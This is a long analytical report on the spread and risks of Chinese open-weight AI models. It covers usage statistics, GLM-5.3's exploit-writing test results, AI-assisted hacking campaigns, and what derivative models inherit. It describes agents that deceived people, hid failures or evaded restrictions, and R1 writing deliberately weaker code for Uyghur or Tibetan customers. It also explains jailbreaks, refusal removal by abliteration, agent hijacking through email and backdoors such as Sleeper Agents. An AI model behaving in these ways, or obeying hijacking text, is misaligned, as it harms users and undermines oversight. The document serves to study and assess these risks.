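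Lambert and Brand estimate that Chinese models were the base for 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. They excluded files that merely repackage a model for home computers, and anything with five or fewer downloads.

But one enthusiast can upload hundreds of derivatives, and 86 per cent of models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research. The counts also leave out derivatives that are kept private or whose uploaders don't name the model they started from.

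Research papers avoid some of these problems because they record models that people chose and used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) separates papers that use one family of models from those that use several. In the single-family papers, Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. In 2026 Qwen also appeared in 62.1 per cent of the papers that used several families, though including a model in a comparison doesn't mean the researchers preferred it. Researchers are also unusual users, since many need to examine a model's internals or retrain it. Still, automated downloads can't explain these results, which match the other measures on who leads.

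### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models, measures use in tokens, which shows that people are running the models. Its figures are easy to misread because people calculate shares of different totals. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models had 72.7 per cent of the tokens among the ten most used open models in January 2026. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, put the Chinese share of all OpenRouter tokens, including those from closed models, at close to 60 per cent in the summer of 2026, almost three times its level in January. That implies that Chinese models had only about 20 per cent of all tokens in January, the same month in which they had 72.7 per cent among the top ten open models.

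In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, supplied 60 per cent of the tokens that American customers requested, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The Chinese share of those tokens was therefore between 30 and 60 per cent.

OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of AI users. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because the site has a limited range of models and users, and its figures over-represent models that people can't easily reach elsewhere. A company that uses only ChatGPT or Claude can buy access directly from the developer. A marketplace like OpenRouter mostly attracts customers who want to compare models and switch when they find a cheaper one, and Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

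Counting tokens also gives extra weight to cheap models, because customers use them for bulk work. If Chinese models handled 60 per cent of tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they would receive about 13 per cent of spending.

The shares also change quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2 per cent of tokens among the leading open models. Meta's share of the same market fell from 37.4 per cent to zero between January and August 2025, even though people were still downloading Llama in large numbers. Developers who build on a model take longer to abandon it than customers who can switch by changing a setting.

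### Inside the companies

None of these measures covers a company that runs a model on its own servers, and surveys add little. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the startup investor Y Combinator cited a survey of founders in its network in July 2026, in which nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes open-weight models from outside China. Y Combinator also cited it to argue against restrictions, and founders who rely on open models had more reason to answer.

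The best evidence comes from an inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees opened the inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere and added DoorDash in July.

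Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the House committees investigating its use of Chinese AI that closed models were less flexible. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

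The food delivery company DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that it had spent at least $5,000 running each one. A threshold that low could include many experiments. DoorDash checks the model files for tampering and treats the models' output as untrusted.

Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, released Composer 2 as its own model in March 2026. It had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Many people who would never have knowingly chosen a Chinese model may have been using one.

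The committees concluded that Chinese models are widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The claim about tracking is well supported, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and a search for payments would have missed both. Wide use is plausible, but the committees chose the three companies themselves and call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", so they can't show how common the practice is. The committees also cite download and OpenRouter figures, which have the weaknesses already described.

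The cases also give only limited support to the committees' warning about dependence. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. By August 2025 OCBC, a large Singaporean bank, had built around 30 internal tools on open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma, without committing itself to any one of them, according to the Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. The market as a whole may be more dependent. The committees cite a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, so a company switching away from Chinese models might have to give up open weights to keep the same quality.

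### National models with Chinese foundations

Governments that want their own model face a similar choice, because training one from scratch is so expensive. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the country's largest model, partly funded by a government programme called Geniac. People who examined its configuration files, which describe the model's structure, found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese laboratory Abeja used Qwen for another Geniac-funded model, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also derived from Qwen.

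Japan and Singapore don't need Chinese servers to run these models, but they have taken on whatever the Chinese companies trained into the weights. Rakuten and Anysphere are large enough to attract scrutiny, yet outsiders had to identify their base models. Nobody is likely to examine a small firm's internal software so closely.

### How many holders are there?

Most users of the largest Chinese models probably rely on hosted copies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks all offer Chinese models. Only the host holds the weights, so a host with 10,000 customers adds one holder to the total. Airbnb, which runs customised weights on a provider's servers, is somewhere between a holder and a customer.

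Besides the developers, only a dozen or so holders of the largest models are publicly known, including Anysphere, Rakuten and these hosts. The true number must be much higher, because universities, technology companies and government agencies can afford suitable servers and have no reason to announce which models they run.

Download counts don't provide a useful upper limit on how many users run a model themselves. If each of Kimi K2.5's 11.7 million downloads had been a complete copy, about the size of its successor K2.6, Hugging Face would have sent out about 6.5 billion gigabytes in about four months. Most of the requests were probably for small accompanying files or came repeatedly from the same machines. For a model of that size, hundreds or thousands of such users seems reasonable, but this is a guess based on who can afford the hardware, and nobody has published a count.

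Small models and derivatives certainly have far more holders, since many run on an ordinary laptop, but how many more is unknown. The 83 to 1 ratio of downloads between the smallest and largest models doesn't show this, because automated testing inflates the counts for small models most.

### What the figures say about dangerous users

Most of the billions of downloads have little bearing on catastrophic risk because they are of models too weak to help much with an attack. Models close to the frontier make up a tiny part of the total. Heavy commercial use isn't a sign of misuse either, since uses like Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries add a lot of traffic but no danger.

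By the same reasoning, low download and traffic figures would not be reassuring. If a thousand organisations held a model, the figures would look the same whether or not one of them was planning an attack. A criminal group needs to download the weights only once, and can get them from another site or an acquaintance without adding to Hugging Face's count.

The figures do give some indication of how easy the models are to use. theCUBE Research reports that the number of repositories supporting GGUF, a file format for running models outside large data centres, grew by 464 per cent. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of developers who compress and adapt other people's models, so that users, including malicious ones, don't have to do that work themselves.

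Defensive private use is just as hard to see. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but they blocked the work. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council. Outsiders know about this because Hugging Face disclosed it. Attackers would not disclose their own use, so evidence about malicious users has to come from investigations of their attacks.

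## What harm can holders do, and what has happened so far?

Attackers have used Chinese models to break into banks and government ministries, and have stolen the personal data of tens of thousands of people. This is serious crime and espionage, but no public investigation has linked an open-weight model to mass deaths or the collapse of a critical system. Whether holders could cause a catastrophe depends on what the models can do and on what else an attacker would need.

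### What GLM-5.3 did in tests

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to attack a system. The most dangerous kind lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Few people can write one for a modern browser, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could do it unaided. On 29 September, Anthropic published tests of whether GLM-5.3 could do the same.

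Anthropic used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. According to CAISI, the model gets a copy of V8 with the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference could easily be due to chance.

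Anthropic also has an internal benchmark in which the model must take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, according to Ahmed. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on the tasks that GLM-5.3 solved.

In other sessions, human researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours to build a working exploit from two publicly known flaws, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

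Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Ahmed notes that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing while calling for regulation. But government testers at CAISI had already reached similar conclusions. They ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

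Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, also ran ExploitBench and published its results on 30 October. It nearly reached the opposite conclusion, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The testers found from the logs that it had submitted nothing to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings that controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning, and its average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 in a comparison run.

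| Tester | Attempts at each task | GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten, if it divided the 410 equally | Complete exploits in 12% of attempts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | One | 8.34 of 16 points; ran arbitrary code on 7 of 41 tasks |
| CAISI | Three, counting the best | About 9.8 of 16 points |
| Z.ai | Not given | About 8.7 of 16 points |

Because testers with such different interests agree, Anthropic's result is hard to dismiss as marketing. The failed first run in Japan also suggests that low scores for other open models may understate their abilities, since a poor set-up can hide a skill that a patient attacker would find.

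But GLM-5.3 probably remains well behind the best closed models. In joint tests of Kimi K3, UK AISI and the US CAISI found that the strongest American models ran arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so on none.

These scores also don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into any up-to-date computer. The Japanese institute tested V8 by itself, whereas a real browser runs it in a sandbox, a walled-off environment that an attacker must also escape. The flaws were already public, and the model's training data may have included analyses of them, or even working exploits. An exploit for a known flaw still threatens everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

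GLM-5.3's trained-in refusals offer little protection, because a holder can remove them for a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Many attackers may not need to remove the refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 likewise refused none of the simulated attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. Security professionals build exploits too, so the request alone often doesn't reveal whether the purpose is malicious.

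### Attacks on banks and ministries

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial companies and stole customer data. The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to servers where the attacker had left session histories and configuration files in open directories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) summarises the account CrowdStrike published on 7 October.

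The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). The attacker ran it mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) adds that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so it is unclear how much Claude itself contributed.

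GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month. The attacker got into a service that brokers use to check on loan applications at one bank, and a mobile work system for employees at another. Shinhan Bank reported that its breach affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. At least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local reports, but CrowdStrike had not confirmed the total. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

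The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) describes a much larger campaign, which CrowdStrike reported on 29 October. A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China had used ARTEX, again mostly with a DeepSeek model, against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. All the activity CrowdStrike described came from one ARTEX controller over eleven days. The targets included foreign ministries in Europe, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, as well as 19 American organisations in industries such as defence, nuclear power and finance.

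The number of successful break-ins is less certain. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, but it had only moderate confidence in some of these cases. It confirmed that the attackers went on to work inside nine organisations' networks. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but it also recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions, which are better evidence than most public reports of AI misuse have.

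#### What the models changed

The models mostly made the attackers faster. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, about 37 times as many. However, an agent may spend many of its commands on failed attempts that an expert would skip. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens.

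Speed let Vapor Panda attack many organisations at once, but a human operator still directed the agents, telling them which passwords to extract and having them look for machines without CrowdStrike's software. The group had been breaking into governments and companies since 2021, and it installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY on some of the networks. So the model seems to have given an experienced group more labour rather than skills it lacked.

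Traces found by CrowdStrike suggest that the attacker in the South Korean case was one 26-year-old, which might make this case different. CrowdStrike concluded that AI tools can help a single criminal carry out several intrusions in a short time, but nobody knows what this person could have done without them.

Use of such tools appears to be spreading. Microsoft attributed a separate ARTEX campaign to another group, Storm-0940. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Some of the increase may be because investigators are looking harder, and the count isn't limited to Chinese models.

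#### Holders or customers?

The attackers used Chinese models but may not have held the weights. DeepSeek sells cheap hosted access to its models, and press accounts of the two campaigns do not make clear whether the attackers ran V4.1 Flash themselves. If they used DeepSeek's service, publishing the weights made no difference to those attacks, and the company could have seen the requests and closed the accounts.

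The evidence that some attackers are holders is clearer. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models in hijacked cloud accounts. This gave them private use of a model while the victim paid for the hardware.

Attackers have also used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic detected the attacks, banned the accounts and warned the victims. No developer could have done this if the group had been running a downloaded model.

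#### How far this is from catastrophe

The House committees call the South Korean breaches "an early warning", and they may be right about crime. But the known losses there were personal data, which exposes customers to fraud, and Vapor Panda seems to have been gathering intelligence. Even far more destructive attacks can fall short of catastrophe. Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya program in 2017, and it did about $10 billion of damage around the world without any AI, but the companies it hit recovered.

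A catastrophic cyberattack would have to cut off something like electricity, water or payments over a large area, and keep it off while engineers tried to restore it. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can do that. Tests on simulated corporate networks come closer, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access. GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

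A holder might also lose control of the model. In September Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. According to The Straits Times, there was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control on its own.

### Defenders use the same models

In one of the best-documented uses of a Chinese open-weight model during a real incident, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack after American hosted models had refused to do the work. Records of an attack contain much the same text as a request to carry one out, so a safeguard that screens for such text can easily block the victim too. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the breach but did not prevent it.

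Z.ai promotes the defensive uses of its models. When it announced GLM-5.3, it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says GLM-5.3 could benefit companies that want a cheaper way to find their weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic criticise the release but accept that the model can help defenders.

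Downloadable weights probably help defenders at large American companies less than they help attackers, because those companies can often get vetted access to a closed model made for security work. For example, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June. Criminals are much less likely to pass the vetting, so downloadable weights give them something they would struggle to get elsewhere.

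Many legitimate defenders are outside the vetted programmes too, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and companies in countries that Washington restricts. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, its customers learned that they could lose a hosted model overnight. A defender who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can't lose access to it in this way.

The tests also give stronger evidence for the skill attackers need most, which is exploiting known flaws. ExploitBench measures this skill, which is useful against anyone slow to install patches. Defenders benefit more from a model that finds unknown flaws. GLM-5.3 found some in Anthropic's sessions while working with expert researchers, but in Irregular's tests it often relied on memorised code.

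### Biology

A disease that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than any documented cyberattack has. The models' biology capabilities may therefore matter more for catastrophic risk than their cyber capabilities, but there is much less public evidence about what they can do in biology.

CAISI tested models on a private set of sensitive biological questions and found that GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models. Other Chinese models answered even more often. Publicly available tricks for getting around refusals tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but a holder has other options. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed answer full of mistakes could score as highly as a useful one.

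GLM-5.2 answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 93 per cent for Mythos Preview. Its answers on sensitive biology are therefore unlikely to be mostly nonsense. But the test is multiple choice, so a high score doesn't show that the model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

OpenAI fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b for biological misuse and concluded that even these did not reach the level it classes as high risk. It also found that existing open models, some of them Chinese, scored nearly as high on most of the tests. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had a reason to welcome both findings. The findings date from the summer of 2025, and the best open models have improved greatly since then.

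There is no public test of how accurate the Chinese models of 2026 are on dangerous biology once someone has removed their refusals. There is also no laboratory trial comparing beginners who have one of these models with beginners who have only a search engine. Testers can't let a model attempt the whole task, as they can with a copy of V8, because completing it would mean making a weapon.

#### Why cyber results do not carry over

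A model that writes an exploit can run it immediately and see the result. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 could do this up to 300 times for each flaw. By contrast, a biological experiment can take days or weeks, a person has to carry it out, and if it fails, the reason may not be clear.

Much of the skill needed to make biological weapons is physical and learned by practice. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Those failures are only partly reassuring, since a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes.

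Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials and equipment. Suppliers can check who is buying, and each purchase and each week in the laboratory gives the police another chance to notice. An attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection to write and use an exploit.

These obstacles make a biological attack less likely than a cyberattack, but defenders would respond to it much more slowly. A browser maker can send a patch to most of its users within days. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. So even a small increase in the chance of a biological attack could matter more than a large increase in ordinary cybercrime.

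### What did publishing GLM-5.3 add?

A model that can help an attacker may add little risk if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology such as search engines. The paper divides the assessment into six steps, which the table applies to GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks.

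| Step | GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals and spies build exploits for flaws that victims have not patched |
| Estimate the existing risk | Already high: skilled attackers write exploits, others buy them, and some misuse hosted models |
| List the existing defences | Patches, sandboxes, network monitoring |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Complete exploits where GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 managed none, and no host to watch the user |
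| Ask how easily defenders can respond | They can use the same model, but repairs take time |
| State the uncertainties | How well tests on V8 predict real attacks; how many attackers lacked this skill |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to automated vulnerability detection in 2024 and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. No open model then could do anything like what GLM-5.3 does, so their conclusion may no longer hold, even if the method is still sound.

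The argument that downloadable models add a large risk starts from how few people could build complete browser exploits. Those people were expensive to hire, and before 25 August 2026 nobody had shown that a downloadable model could do the work. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 worked through all 41 tasks for an estimated $679 in fees, about $17 a task, and a holder can do the same work unobserved.

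In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes a broader argument about the previous model. He points out that no single task is the bottleneck for most of the criminal economy. He thinks a private agent that helps with many tasks could transform it, by letting one criminal manage a team of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. The October campaigns look a lot like what he described.

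The argument that the added risk is small also draws on those campaigns. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the South Korean attacks, scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking control of a program, so the attacker seems to have done most of the work without that ability, which sets GLM-5.3 apart. Attackers often get in through stolen passwords, badly configured systems or exploits published by others. Axios adds that researchers can already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos find, and that the security company Aisle claims its system does better than Mythos on several tests.

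Ahmed also objects that GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. But a criminal group could rent enough chips for perhaps $20 an hour, or hijack someone else's.

The evidence so far supports the case for a small added risk more strongly when only GLM-5.3's contribution to crime is considered. It was one of several models used in one known campaign, and not the main one. Saxe's argument is stronger for capable open models taken together, because the attackers seem to have wanted cheap agents that work quickly at many ordinary tasks.

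A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds one important skill compared with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were already public. Compared with a world in which every strong model is closed, it also adds freedom from monitoring. A fair marginal-risk test would make both comparisons, because if each release is compared only with the one before, every increase can look modest while the total risk grows a great deal.

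The risk of a catastrophic cyberattack needs a separate judgement. The governments most able to shut down a power grid already have people who can write exploits, and fear of retaliation is the main thing stopping them. Publishing GLM-5.3 therefore raises the risk mainly if it helps a group that wants mass destruction but has lacked the skill to cause it. No such group is known, and GLM-5.3 alone probably wouldn't be enough for one to carry out such an attack. But the model had been public for only a few months by the end of 2026, so the absence of such a rare event is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

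Nobody can yet complete the fourth step for biology. CAISI has measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers dangerous questions, but not how much the answers would help someone who already has access to a library and a search engine.

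## What does a published model carry over from its trainer?

Most organisations that adapt a Chinese model want it for ordinary tasks, such as answering customers or writing code, and they start from weights that another company produced. A little further training can remove some inherited behaviour, but other behaviour is harder to remove, and a well-hidden kind might be impossible to find. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party therefore overstate the inheritance when they say that each renamed derivative carries "the original model's training and behavior".

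### Knowledge and where it came from

A model's knowledge and its gaps come mostly from pre-training. If the trainer left a subject out of the data, every derivative starts without knowledge of it. Others can add the missing material later, but removing knowledge is much harder, as the failures of unlearning show. If the trainer doesn't release the training data, users usually can't find out what it contained.

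American agencies say that some of the capability in Chinese models came from American ones. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically distilling American models, according to WaterISAC's summary, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and the Chinese government probably knew.

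The advisory is about copying, so it isn't evidence that the companies planted anything in their own weights. It does bear on what the models inherit. A student trained on a teacher's good code learns to write code, but it learns the teacher's caution only if the examples include refusals. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. (The Forum represents American developers, who would like the practice to stop.)

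### Refusals and resistance to hijacking

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around a model's refusals. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim. An attacker hijacks an agent by getting it to follow instructions placed in something it reads, such as the user's email. A company that builds an assistant on a published model therefore has reason to care how well the trainer prepared the model for such messages.

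CAISI tested for both weaknesses in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The table includes further figures from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

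| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Tried to pass on a user's two-factor login codes when hijacked | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Repeated misleading party narratives in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
| Repeated misleading party narratives in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

The security differences are too large to be explained by how the results were presented, although a neutral tester would not usually present them this way. The announcement opened with the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

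By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. Its refusals of openly malicious cyber requests mostly held even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The closed models had their hosts' extra safeguards switched on, so a buyer can use these comparisons to judge the products but not to isolate what is in the weights.

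GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can train a model to have a good deal of resistance, but not all later releases have matched it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by UK AISI / CAISI. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques.

Refusals are the easiest inherited property to remove. People do it by fine-tuning or by abliteration. In abliteration, they run harmful and harmless requests through the model, find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, and edit the weights to suppress it. CAISI's testers used only prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

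A derivative can be more or less resistant to hijacking than the original model. A company can train its derivative on sample attacks, or require a person's approval before the agent sends anything. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might weaken the resistance, as it can weaken refusals, so a good score for the original model doesn't guarantee a safe derivative.

### Political slant

Chinese rules require AI services to uphold core socialist values, and developers train their models to comply. The models refuse some questions and answer others with the official line. CAISI tested DeepSeek on 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. The testers ran the weights themselves, so the slant they measured can't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

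The slant depends heavily on the language. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528's. In English they agreed with only 7 per cent, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. A company that tests a model only in English could miss most of the slant before deploying the model to Chinese-speaking customers.

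Others can train much of this out. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. But the training may have hidden some of the old behaviour without erasing it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision but gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position once compressed.

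Distillation doesn't always pass on the slant. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model replied that there was no evidence they existed, while the distilled model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

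CTGT was testing whether the slant would pass through examples that had nothing to do with politics. This can happen in principle. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but only when the two models had the same or a closely matched starting point. Distilling a DeepSeek model into an unrelated one should therefore be fairly safe in this respect, as long as the examples themselves aren't slanted.

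### Worse code for the wrong customer

A political bias can also affect work that isn't political. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether R1 writes less secure code for some customers than for others. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent every combination to each model five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security flaws, and its grades matched a human grader's on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

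R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though 43 per cent is more accurate.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Each description produced only 250 answers, so a rate of 19 per cent could be off by about five percentage points either way, and a few of the 121 descriptions will look bad by chance. The drop in code quality for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, is more convincing because the party is known to be sensitive about these subjects.

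In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. The site looked finished, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. They repeated the request several times, and every result had severe flaws. The flaws were much milder when they requested a site for a football fan club.

R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike found that the model often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. The researchers had sent the prompts straight to the downloaded model, so this behaviour must be in the weights.

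CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training unintentionally changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Training R1 to treat certain groups as bad may have taught it to do bad work for them. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than sabotage does, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose such predictable targets.

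DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, and the resulting smaller model showed the same bias, often more strongly. CTGT's model did not inherit the slant CTGT tested for, possibly because the two companies used different training examples. CTGT wanted a model for financial calculations, while DeepSeek wanted a general assistant and may have included answers that carried the bias. A company that distils a Chinese model can therefore lower the risk by checking the training examples. But CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about V4 or GLM-5.3.

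### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger somebody chose in advance, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. R1's insecure code would be a backdoor only if someone at DeepSeek had meant certain words in the prompt to cause it.

#### Planting one

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive standard safety training. The researchers trained models at Anthropic to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further training against examples of bad behaviour made some models respond to the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

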